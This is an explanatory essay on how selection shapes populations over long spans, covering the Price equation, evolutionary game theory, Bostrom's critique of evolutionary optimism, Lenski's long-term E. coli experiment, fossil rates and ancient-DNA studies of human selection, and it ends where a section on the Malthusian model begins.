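# Selection over very long time spans and the limits of extrapolating present trends

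## How selection works and why a trend can mislead

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some heritable types multiply faster than others. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, and most of its mathematics comes from biology, but the same arithmetic holds for anything that multiplies and passes on whatever made it multiply, including family customs, business methods, ways of investing and computer programs. Because small differences in growth rate compound, a type too rare to show up in any survey can later make up nearly the whole population through slightly faster growth alone.

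Extending a present trend can produce a wrong forecast because a trend is usually an average over a population, such as average family size or average savings. That average can fall for a long time while the type that will eventually determine it is becoming more common. Over a few decades this rarely matters, but over thousands of years, or thousands of generations of something that copies itself quickly, it can matter more than everything else in the forecast. Selection also affects whether improvements last, because a good custom or institution persists only if the people, firms or countries that keep it up aren't outcompeted by those that drop it.

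### Three requirements

For selection to occur, members of a population must differ in some trait (variation), pass it on (inheritance), and multiply at different rates because of it (unequal growth). The trait can pass from parents to offspring, from teachers to pupils, or from originals to copies. Biologists call the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment its *fitness*, a term that does not imply the type is good.

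*Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) defines natural selection as heritable differences *causing* systematic differences in reproductive success. If a storm happens to kill most of the blue-eyed people on a small island, blue eyes become rarer, but this isn't selection because eye colour didn't affect who died. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift. They mostly average out in a large population, but in a small one they can outweigh a slight advantage.

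Selection can act without inheritance, which is easy to overlook outside biology. Imagine a town where bad restaurants close and new ones open with menus drawn at random. The restaurants still open after five years will be better than the average newcomer, but next year's newcomers will be no better than this year's. Thomas and colleagues discuss natural systems roughly like this, such as microbial communities and the chemical networks that preceded life, in which some arrangements outlast others without leaving offspring. These systems improve by repeatedly filtering new arrangements. Where inheritance is strong, each round can build on the last, so selection can carry a population far from its starting point.

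### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published in the early 1970s an equation that separates selection from everything else that can change an average:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a trait, meaning any measurable property, $\bar{z}$ is its average in the population, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A member's fitness $w$ is the number of descendants it contributes (counting itself, if it survives). Average fitness $\bar{w}$ equals the population's growth factor, so 1.01 means growth of 1%. The selection part, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The transmission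 part, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, is the average of $\Delta z$ over all parents, weighted by fitness, where $\Delta z$ is the average trait of a parent's descendants minus the parent's own trait.

Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, give an example with three annual plants that bear 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 kg of fruit, an average of 1.1 kg. The first two leave one offspring each and the third leaves two. The soil also changes, so that every offspring bears 0.1 kg more than its parent. Next year's four plants bear 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.6 kg, an average of 1.3 kg. Average fitness is 4/3, and the covariance and the transmission average are each 2/15, so after division by 4/3 each accounts for 0.1 kg of the rise. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell that half the gain came from the most productive plant's extra offspring and half from the soil.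 Either cause may stop while the other continues.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows that the selection part equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. This part is zero if the trait doesn't vary or isn't associated with growth, which is Darwin's argument in mathematical form. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, emphasizes that the transmission part covers everything other than selection, including mutation, imperfect copying, new food sources and even lightning.

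Animal breeders use a simplified version, $R = Sh^2$, which Frank derives from the full equation. $S$ is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the herd's average, and $R$ is how far their offspring's average lies above the herd's. $h^2$ is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within one population that is due to genetic differences. If a breeder picks animals that average 10 kg heavier than the herd and heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average about 3 kg heavier than the herd, other things equal. The other 7 kg came from feed, luck and other causes that parents do not pass on.

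The Price equation cannot forecast evolution by itself. Given two generations and a record of who descends from whom, it accounts for the change between them exactly. Predicting the next generation requires new fitnesses and new parent–offspring differences, which the first calculation does not contain. Some critics conclude that the equation is empty. The biologist Martin Nowak and his co-author Roger Highfield dismissed it as a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank answers that he used the word "tautology" himself in 1995, meaning an exact equivalence, and that much of mathematics consists of those. Gardner responds to the football comparison that a child learning the game does need to know that goals decide it. Price himself was disappointed with the equation. *The early rise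 and spread of evolutionary game theory* recounts a letter of August 1973 to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, in which Price called it less useful than he had thought because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. Duthie and Luque describe the debate as still open.

The critics have a point about long-range forecasting, whether or not they are right about the equation's value to biologists. Any claim about where selection leads after a thousand generations depends on an assumption about how fitness and transmission will behave in the meantime, and that assumption has to come from outside the equation.

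### A small advantage and a long wait

If a type makes up one in a million of a population and multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest, the ratio of its numbers to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. It reaches half the population after $n$ generations, where $1.01^n = 1{,}000{,}000$, which gives $n \approx 1{,}390$. That takes about 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but about 27 years for something that copies itself weekly.

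A type with a 1% advantage stays rare for most of the time it takes to become common. If carriers of the advantage are scored as $z=1$ and everyone else as $z=0$, the selection part of the Price equation is roughly $0.01 \times p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the type's share of the population. At one in a million, the share grows by about one hundred-millionth per generation. At one half, it grows by a quarter of a percentage point, 250,000 times as much. The type therefore spends about 930 generations below 1% of the population, then takes about 460 more to reach half and another 460 to reach 99%. Starting at one in a billion makes the wait to reach half only 50% longer, whereas halving the advantage doubles it.

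The calculation leaves out chance, which often eliminates a type while it has only a few carriers. It also assumes that the advantage stays at 1% throughout. That is doubtful for humans, because climate, diet and customs change over 35,000 years. It is much more plausible for the weekly copier, which needs only 27 years of reasonably constant conditions.

### A decline that reverses itself

In a hypothetical population of 100, 99 members belong to a type that shrinks by 1% per generation, and one belongs to a type that grows by 2%. Both rates stay constant. The last column of the table extrapolates the whole population's decline in the first generation, which is 0.97%.

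| Generation | Shrinking type | Growing type | Total | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 60 | 3 | 63 | 61 |
| 100 | 36 | 7 | 43 | 38 |
| 131 | 27 | 13 | 40 | 28 |
| 227 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 11 |
| 300 | 5 | 380 | 385 | 5 |

The total falls for about 130 generations, to about 40, and is back at 100 after about 227. It stops falling when the growing type reaches a third of the population, because that type's 2% gain then offsets the 1% loss among the other two thirds. With human generations, the decline would last more than 3,000 years. A demographer at generation 50 with a perfect record of totals would find that the trend line had been accurate to within two individuals, and would have no statistical reason to distrust it. The demographer could have foreseen the turn only by counting the two types separately.

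Recovery is not certain. If the single founder of the growing type dies childless, or has children who take after the majority, the population keeps falling until it dies out.

Putting fitness itself in the place of the trait $z$ shows what drives the turn. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, goes through the derivation of a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If each type's fitness is fixed and offspring copy their parents exactly, the transmission part vanishes and average fitness rises each generation by

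$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall under these conditions. It keeps rising until only the fastest type present is left. In the population of 100, the variance is tiny at first because only one member differs from the rest. When the two types are equally common, it is about 25 times as large.

Exact copying is a strong condition, and Harris shows what can happen without it. Picture designs spread out along a line, with fitness highest at one point and falling away on both sides. Let $\nu$ be the square of the ratio between the typical size of a copying error and the width of the peak. The long-run growth factor of a lineage living on that peak is then

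$$\lambda = f_{max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}}$$

where $f_{max}$ is the fitness of the best design. Suppose the best design on a narrow peak multiplies by 1.5 per generation, but errors are as large as the peak is wide, so that $\nu=1$. The lineage settles at a growth factor of 0.93 and dwindles, because most of its offspring fall off the peak. A rival on a broad plateau, whose best design multiplies by only 1.1 but whose errors are a tenth of the plateau's width, settles at 1.05 and takes over. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that bear it out. For customs and institutions the moral is that a very successful way of life may still lose out if few people manage to teach it accurately.

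### Gains that lower the average

The other condition behind Fisher's result is fixed fitness, which fails whenever a type's success depends on who else is in the population. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, is an example. Members of a population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, and offspring behave as their parents did.

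If a share $p$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator's expected payoff is $3p$ and a defector's is $5p + (1-p)$, or $1+4p$. Defectors therefore lead by $1+p$, which is positive for every mixture, so their share keeps growing. As it grows, the population's average payoff, $1+3p-p^2$, falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

The Price equation splits the change in average payoff into a selection part and a transmission part, and the loss comes from the transmission part. When half the population cooperates, cooperators get 1.5, defectors get 3, and the average is 2.25. Defectors have more offspring because their payoff is higher, and this selection part alone would raise the average by 0.25. But only a third of the next generation cooperates, so defectors have fewer people to exploit and cooperators have fewer to cooperate with. A cooperator's payoff falls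 to 1 and a defector's to 2.33. These drops make up the transmission part, which is −0.61, so the average falls to 1.89.

This result depends heavily on random pairing. If cooperators met only cooperators, they would get 3 against the defectors' 1 and would take over. Gardner describes how biologists explained altruism in a similar way. An act that harms the individual performing it can spread when its benefits go mainly to relatives, who tend to share the disposition to perform it. So competition doesn't necessarily erode cooperation. The outcome in each case depends on who meets whom and who bears the harm, and it can't be inferred for the whole population from a run of individual successes.

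### Equilibrium and disequilibrium

A population of defectors is in an *evolutionary equilibrium*, meaning that no available variant grows faster than those already present. A lone cooperator would get a payoff of 0, while the defectors would get 1. The equilibrium depends on which variants are available, so an invention or an immigrant can end one that looked permanent.

A population can have more than one such state to head for, as the game of hawk and dove shows. Two animals want something worth 4. Hawks fight for it, and doves share it or give way. A hawk meeting a dove takes the 4, two doves average 2 each, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that subtracts 10 from its payoff, so they average −3 each. Hawks do well when rare and badly when common, so the population settles at 40% hawks, with an average payoff of 1.2. (A population of only doves would average 2, but hawks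 could invade it.) If the animals can tell owners from intruders, there are two stable arrangements: owners fight and intruders give way, or the reverse. Once either is common, animals that depart from it do worse, so the outcome depends on the population's history and can't be predicted from the payoffs alone.

In a rock-paper-scissors game, paper spreads in a population of rock, scissors spreads once paper is common, and rock returns once scissors is common. The three strategies balance at one third each, but when wins and losses are equal in size, nothing pulls the population back to that balance after a disturbance, and the shares keep cycling. If paper rises for a hundred generations, that is a real trend with a real cause, but it will reverse as scissors spreads.

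*Evolutionary disequilibrium* is a state in which inherited dispositions no longer maximise fitness because the environment changed faster than selection could follow. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity is in this state. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Desires for sex and for looking after children once produced plenty of offspring without anyone wanting descendants in the abstract, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. If technology and social organisation stopped changing, Bostrom expects that people's preferences would eventually catch up, either through genes, since fertility is partly heritable, or faster through culture.

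On this view, much of what seems normal about the present exists because selection has not yet responded to a change in the environment. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* extends this idea to institutions. Many practices survive today although they seem to put the countries that follow them at a disadvantage. His example, which he admits is controversial, is restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Such practices may survive because technology has been changing too quickly for any set of institutions to spread far before conditions change again, rather than because competition no longer matters. If technological change slowed, selection would have time to work again. The argument depends on that condition, and rapid change might continue for a long time, but it still weakens the inference from two unusual centuries to the next two hundred.

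### The Panglossian view

Bostrom uses these ideas to argue against an optimistic view he calls Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who holds that all is for the best. On this view, past progress is good reason to expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. The evidence for it includes life's development from simple replicators to creatures with minds and language, and the longer lives, greater knowledge and far higher productivity of the last few hundred years.

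One of Bostrom's two objections is that the record may owe a great deal to luck, which observers are badly placed to notice. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before observers evolve. All observers will then live on the remaining 0.1% and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always survived long enough to produce observers, so Bostrom concludes that the evidence does not favour this more hopeful hypothesis. This filtering of evidence by the conditions needed for observers to exist is called an *observation selection effect*. Getting around it would take a close study of the details of evolutionary history, which he does not attempt.

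Philosophers disagree about what one's own existence is evidence for, and those who think it favours hypotheses with many observers will not accept that the record is neutral. Selection also affects mainly the part of the record that had to happen before anyone could examine it. People in 1700 could already wonder about progress, and they could have done so even if life expectancy had not later doubled. The objection therefore mostly does not apply to recent gains in health and wealth, although it does apply to the survival of the species since 1700.

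The other objection also applies to the recent gains. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the trend need not continue, because what multiplied fastest under past conditions may not do so under later ones. The defectors' takeover is a small model of this, in which the average falls without any catastrophe. Bostrom sketches two scenarios, both involving minds that can be copied, in which competition removes what people value while complexity and intelligence keep increasing. He does not claim that either will happen. He argues for agnosticism rather than confidence, which only requires that the scenarios be possible and that the past record give little reason to rule them out.

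The Panglossian view overlooks what Assadi calls *evolutionary futures*, in which rivalry among people, firms or states pushes events onto a course that hardly anybody would have picked. Such futures may be good or bad. The term excludes extinction, competition that someone set up for a purpose (as when a government lets firms compete for customers), and compromises that satisfy nobody completely but that the leading actors could have reached by bargaining. According to Assadi, competition may lead to an evolutionary future by settling into a stable equilibrium that lasts indefinitely, or by changing what the actors want, so that even if they later gain control over events, they will choose differently from their predecessors.

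### Five questions

Whether selection will overturn a trend depends on particulars, and the same five questions bring them out for bacteria, families, investors or software.

1. **Is there heritable variation in growth?** Without it, the trend line in the population of 100 would have been correct for ever. The variation may be too rare to show in an average, so one has to look for it among the types that grow fastest.

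2. **Is transmission faithful enough?** Genes pass through thousands of generations with few errors. A custom may lose half its followers' children in one, and then it needs either more children or converts just to stand still.

3. **Does the environment hold still long enough?** The measure is the number of generations that selection needs, which for a 1% advantage runs to hundreds or more. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves that selection tends to reinforce itself over time when the environment has no effect, and that environmental effects can either disrupt the process or amplify it. A change of environment is therefore no guarantee of a reprieve.

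4. **Can anyone stop the competition?** Assadi names three things that could, in principle: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its rivals. Bostrom puts his hopes in the first or something like it, a single highest decision-making power that he calls a singleton. A farmer who controls which animals breed has the same power over a herd.

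5. **Does what wins coincide with what is valued?** Sometimes it does, as when honest traders attract more custom. Bostrom's reminder that it need not is a plague that kills every mammal on Earth: the germs would have proved fitter, and nobody would call their victory a good thing.

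## Bacteria, fossils and ancient DNA: what long records of selection show

A forecast of selection depends on assumptions about future growth rates, and biologists can check those assumptions only where a long record exists. The most detailed record covers more than 80,000 generations of laboratory bacteria. Fossils cover millions of years in far less detail, and DNA from old skeletons now covers roughly the last 10,000 years of human evolution in Europe and the Near East. The bacteria's average growth was surprisingly easy to forecast. Trends in wild animals and humans have been much less dependable, and a likely reason for the difference is that the experimenters kept the bacteria's environment constant.

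### Twelve populations in flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve nearly identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each lives in a flask of liquid with a little glucose, which the cells use up within a day. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each culture into a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out again. That takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings, so Lenski (2017) counts 6.6 generations a day. The bacteria reproduce by dividing and do not swap genes, so new variation comes only from mutation. Each population has had billions of mutations.

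Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample of each population. Thawed cells start growing again, so researchers can make bacteria compete against their own distant ancestors. As *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes, they mix the two in equal proportions, let them grow for a day, and count the colonies each produces before and after. (A harmless genetic marker turns one competitor's colonies red on a special plate and leaves the other's white.) If the evolved type grows from $E_0$ to $E_1$ cells and the ancestor from $A_0$ to $A_1$, relative fitness is

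$$w = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_0)}{\ln(A_1/A_0)}$$

This is a ratio of growth rates, unlike the count of descendants in the Price equation. If the evolved cells multiply 170-fold in a day while the ancestors multiply 30-fold, $w$ is 5.14/3.40, or 1.51, so the evolved type grows 51% faster.

Lenski ran the first 75,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). The bacteria then spent 7,000 generations in Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas before returning to Michigan. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the count restarted at 82,000 on 10 September 2025 and the team froze samples at generation 82,500 that November. At 6.6 generations a day, an uninterrupted run would have reached about 84,600 by early October 2026.

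### Forecasting average fitness

*Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) tracks fitness through 50,000 generations. In a single population, fitness rises in steps as successive beneficial mutations take over. The average across populations is much smoother and rises ever more slowly, reaching about 1.7 by the end.

Two simple curves describe such a slowing rise. One is a hyperbola, $w = 1 + \frac{at}{t+b}$, where $w$ is fitness, $t$ is the number of generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. It levels off at $1+a$, so the bacteria would eventually run out of ways to improve. The other is a power law, $w = (bt+1)^a$, with its own constants, which also slows down but has no ceiling. Late in the process, each doubling of time multiplies fitness by the same factor.

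The curves are hard to tell apart early on. In the table below, the hyperbola has $a = 0.7$ and $b = 5{,}000$, and the power law has $a = 0.095$ and $b = 0.005$. These constants are illustrative, chosen to give gains of about the right size.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| 20,000 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
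| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Someone with measurements from only the first 20,000 generations could easily pick the wrong curve. Wiser and colleagues therefore fitted both a hyperbola and a power law to early data and compared the forecasts with later measurements. The hyperbola's forecasts of improvement were consistently too low, while the power law's were close. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* extended the comparison by 10,000 generations, and the power law again did better.

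Wiser and colleagues also derived the power law from a model with two effects. In the first, called clonal interference, two beneficial mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine without sex, so the cells' descendants compete and one mutation is usually lost. The second is that a given mutation tends to help a well-adapted cell less than a poorly adapted one. Yeast populations also gain fitness along predictable, slowing paths, according to *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*.

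Physics must limit how fast a cell can divide, so the claim that fitness has no ceiling can't be literally true. The limit may be too far off to matter, though, since the illustrative power law reaches a fitness of only 4.3 after a billion generations. The data support forecasts only for a few times as long as the period used to fit the curve, and only in an environment that hardly changes.

The smooth average also hides differences in how the populations evolve. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013) studied one population in which a mutation had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two later lineages lowered the rate again by 40–60%, and both spread because accurate copying had become more valuable as the scope for improvement shrank. The strength of genetic drift, the random variation in how many descendants individuals leave,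 can also evolve. In a preprint, *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) compared two of the populations and found that drift diverged sharply after about 2,000 generations, becoming 1.5 to 5 times as strong in one as in the other. A new beneficial mutation therefore has about half the chance of getting established in the population with stronger drift.

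A trait that gives no advantage can also spread just as if it were being selected for. Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers in Texas, describes an example in *Ara+3: The Red Scare* (2024). One population had always produced white colonies, but at generation 80,000 a single colony among a hundred or so was red. By generation 80,500 red and white were about equally common, and at 80,767 she counted 54 red colonies and no white ones. The mutation that causes the colour has no effect on growth in the flasks, so Morton concludes that it must have been carried along by a beneficial mutation in the same cells.

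### One innovation in twelve populations

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations used it. By about generation 31,500, cells in one flask had acquired the ability, and that population became larger and more diverse.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the ability to use citrate. It might need a single extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only in cells with the right earlier mutations. They could test these explanations with the frozen samples. If one rare mutation were enough, cells from the start of the experiment should be as likely to produce citrate users as cells from generation 30,000.

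The team restarted evolution from cells frozen at many different generations, in three rounds. Citrate users appeared in 4 of 72 replays in the first round, 5 of 340 in the second and 8 of 2,800 in the third. All 17 came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral type or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, though citrate use still evolved only rarely after that.

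Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. In the early years, other mutations offered large gains, and a lineage that acquired one could outcompete a lineage that was evolving towards citrate use.

Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde, who belong to a group that obtained citrate users within about a hundred generations by selecting for them directly, dispute the usual view that the long wait shows how much history matters. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they acknowledge that no further cases have arisen in Lenski's flasks. Their group's result is good evidence that *E. coli* can acquire the ability fairly readily under suitable conditions. It doesn't make the event in Lenski's flasks any easier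 to forecast, since twelve populations under the same conditions have produced one case in over 80,000 generations. An observer at generation 20,000 with the right curve could have predicted average fitness at generation 50,000 quite well, but would have had no reason to expect that one population would soon be feeding on citrate.

What happened next was also hard to predict. The older type survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released, and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that the citrate users had improved enough to drive it out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, they tested this by rerunning the last stretch before the extinction from frozen samples. The older type survived every time and could even reinvade the population that had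 lost it, so the researchers infer that some unnoticed disturbance in the laboratory caused the extinction.

Coexistence has also arisen without citrate. Cells that grow fast on glucose excrete acetate and are slow to switch to eating it, which leaves room for a slower-growing type that switches quickly. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023) report in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* that the two types coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. A forecast that the fastest grower on glucose would take over completely would have been wrong.

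Bajić, Vila and colleagues tried to measure how quickly such complications make predictions unreliable in *On the deformability of an empirical fitness landscape by microbial evolution* (2018). A fitness landscape assigns each genetic make-up its reproductive success in a given environment. Some mutations change the environment, for instance by making cells release a new nutrient, and this changes the landscape for their descendants. The team found that this rarely affects evolution a few mutations ahead but can matter a great deal further on. Forecasts a few mutations ahead may therefore be accurate even when longer ones fail.

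### Fast change that does not accumulate

Fossils record evolution under conditions that no one kept constant. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared hundreds of measured rates of evolution and found that rates were lower when measured over longer intervals. Rates measured over a few years of laboratory selection were hundreds of thousands of times as high as those measured from fossils over millions of years.

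Some of this is a matter of arithmetic. A rate is net change divided by time, so movements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that a trait's average shifts by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, where the standard deviation measures the ordinary spread among individuals. That is too little for anyone to notice from one generation to the next. In an animal with 25-year generations, a million years is 40,000 generations, and if every shift were in the same direction the total would be

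$$0.01 \times 40{,}000 = 400 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If a trait shifted by 0.01 standard deviations per generation in the same direction for 40,000 generations, or about a million years, it would change by 400 standard deviations. For human height, where a standard deviation is about 7 cm, the average person would end up 28 metres taller. Nothing like this appears in the fossil record. If each generation's shift were instead up or down at random, the typical net change would be $0.01 \times \sqrt{40{,}000}$, or 2 standard deviations. The shift per generation is the same size in both cases, so measuring it accurately is almost no help in predicting where the trait will be in a million years.

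Actual body sizes follow neither pattern. Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, combined more than 8,000 data points from historical studies, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over intervals shorter than about a million years, size often changed fast but stayed within a limited range, and the changes did not accumulate. Over intervals of 1 million to 360 million years, differences grew with time. The best-fitting model had bounded fluctuations interrupted by rare, large and lasting shifts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations follow small local changes in the best size for a way of life, while the lasting shifts happen when a species adopts a new way of life.

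That explanation is tentative. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Want evolutionary change* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), was not convinced and wanted traits other than body size tested. The pattern has held up better. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* describes bounded change over roughly a million years or less as a common finding in large datasets. Landis and Schraiber (2017), in *Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes*, model the record as long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts, using mathematics also applied to stock prices. A burst on this timescale need not be sudden from one generation to the next. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, show that many small steps biased in one direction can account for large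 shifts.

Biologists have several candidate reasons for the million years of going nowhere:

- **Fluctuating selection.** Conditions that favour larger animals in one century may favour smaller ones in the next. Selection can then be strong in every generation and still produce little net change.
- **Constraints.** A larger body needs more food and thicker bones, and genes that increase size may harm something else. A simple shortage of heritable variation is less plausible, because rapid change over short periods shows that there is usually some to work with.
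- **Moving optima.** Each species may have a best size for its way of life, which moves about but stays within limits. Selection pulls the population towards it and weakens when the population arrives.

Each of these explains why species change little, but with moving optima it isn't obvious why the best size should stay within limits for so long. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* (De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that it often doesn't stay within them. When the optimum moves faster than a population can adapt, the population dies out, so the lineages that survive to leave a long fossil record are mostly those whose optimum stayed nearby. In the paper's simulations, allowing for extinction greatly widened the range of conditions that would produce apparent stability. Bostrom's argument against the Panglossian view uses the same kind of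 filter, applied to planets.

It is also unclear what causes the rare lasting shifts. Oregon State University, where Uyeda worked, noted that climate change alone does not seem to be the cause, since many species stayed much the same while climates changed dramatically. A forecaster would need to know how far away the optimum is and whether it is about to move permanently, but cannot learn either from the current rate of change.

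### Ten thousand years of human genes

Ancient DNA fills part of the gap between laboratory cultures and fossils. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years, 10,016 of them with newly reported data, and from 6,438 modern people. An allele, which is one version of a stretch of DNA, can become more common because its carriers leave more children, because migrants bring it, or by chance. The team therefore tested, for each of 9.7 million variants, whether a steady advantage predicts the variant's frequency better than the individuals' genetic relatedness does alone.

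They found 479 separate places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99%. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found at most 21. Outside a region of immune genes, the median advantage was 0.86% per generation, close to the 1% in the previous section's worked example. A looser test picks out 7,689 places, about half of which are likely to be false positives. From this, the team projects a total of at least 3,800 independent signals of selection outside the immune region, including those already found, although it can't identify most of them individually.

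At a steady 0.86% per generation, an allele needs about 1,070 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or roughly 27,000 years. If selection this strong had acted on so many alleles for tens of thousands of years, populations in different parts of the world should now differ completely at many places in the genome. Earlier research found only a handful of such places. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the advantages can't have been constant, even though their method assumes constancy in order to detect them. When they re-estimated selection in windows of 2,000 years, some alleles had clearly changed direction:

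| Gene and present-day effect of the allele | Rise | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| *TYK2*, higher risk of tuberculosis | From about 0% to 9%, between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago | Down to about 3% |
| *HLA-DRB1*, higher risk of multiple sclerosis | From about 0% to 16%, between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago | Falling |
| *HFE*, iron overload | From about 1% to 5%, between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago | About 4% today |

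The *HFE* decline is too slight to establish selection against the allele, but the change from its earlier rise is statistically clear. The *TYK2* allele would be common by now if it had kept growing as it was 3,000 years ago. The team suspects that different diseases became widespread at different times.

Selection may also have become more intense, which could explain the missing differences. The team finds stronger selection on immune and metabolic traits in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations and living close to animals. Both explanations may be partly right, and both make it risky to project the trends of the last few thousand years backwards or forwards.

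Many traits depend on thousands of alleles with tiny effects. The researchers calculated polygenic scores for such traits by adding up the alleles a person carries, weighted by each allele's association with the trait today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for body fat fell by about 1.04 standard deviations, the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74, and the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74. With 25-year generations, a change of one standard deviation in 10,000 years is 0.0025 standard deviations per generation. Over a million years, that rate would add up to 100 standard deviations. The fossil record gives good reason to doubt that such shifts continue for long.

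In 2019 two teams showed that studies using these scores had exaggerated selection for height in Europe, because researchers had not fully separated the effects of genes from differences between populations. Akbari and colleagues reproduce the problem, and their correction removes a huge apparent trend in the height score. The trend in the score for years of schooling remained when they used gene effects estimated in East Asia, where the same population differences could not produce a false signal. Estimates from within families, which best separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the family environment, gave only weak support, with a 1.6% to 2.9% probability of so strong a result arising by chance.

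The evidence for individual alleles also has weak points. The raw test produced far too many strong signals, so the team set its threshold by checking where associations with present-day traits stopped becoming more frequent. Simulations support that choice, but the count of 479 depends on it. Of 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had reported as selected, 20 failed the new test, apparently in most cases because those studies had not fully allowed for the mixing of populations. Directional selection also accounts for only about 2% of the changes in allele frequency that the team measured. Most of the rest reflects migration, chance and selection that fluctuates or resists change.

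The traits that selection favoured are harder still to identify. Dutchen (2026) notes in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* that more than half of the genes have known links to disease or other traits today, but why each was useful in prehistory remains unclear. One allele that now protects against HIV rose from about 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, long before HIV existed and too early for the medieval Black Death, which researchers once proposed as the cause. Selection could hardly have favoured years of schooling in people who had no schools. The alleles behind the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on a different trait. Most of the score's rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and selection has lowered it in Iceland over the past century.

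## Farming, industry and income per head

About 12,000 years ago some foragers began to grow crops, and farming eventually replaced foraging almost everywhere. After 1800, industry raised incomes far above what farmers had known. Farming produced much more food from the same land, yet the people who ate it may have lived worse than foragers did. Some economists expect the gains from industry to disappear in a similar way. Their reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who set it out in 1798.

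### The Malthusian model

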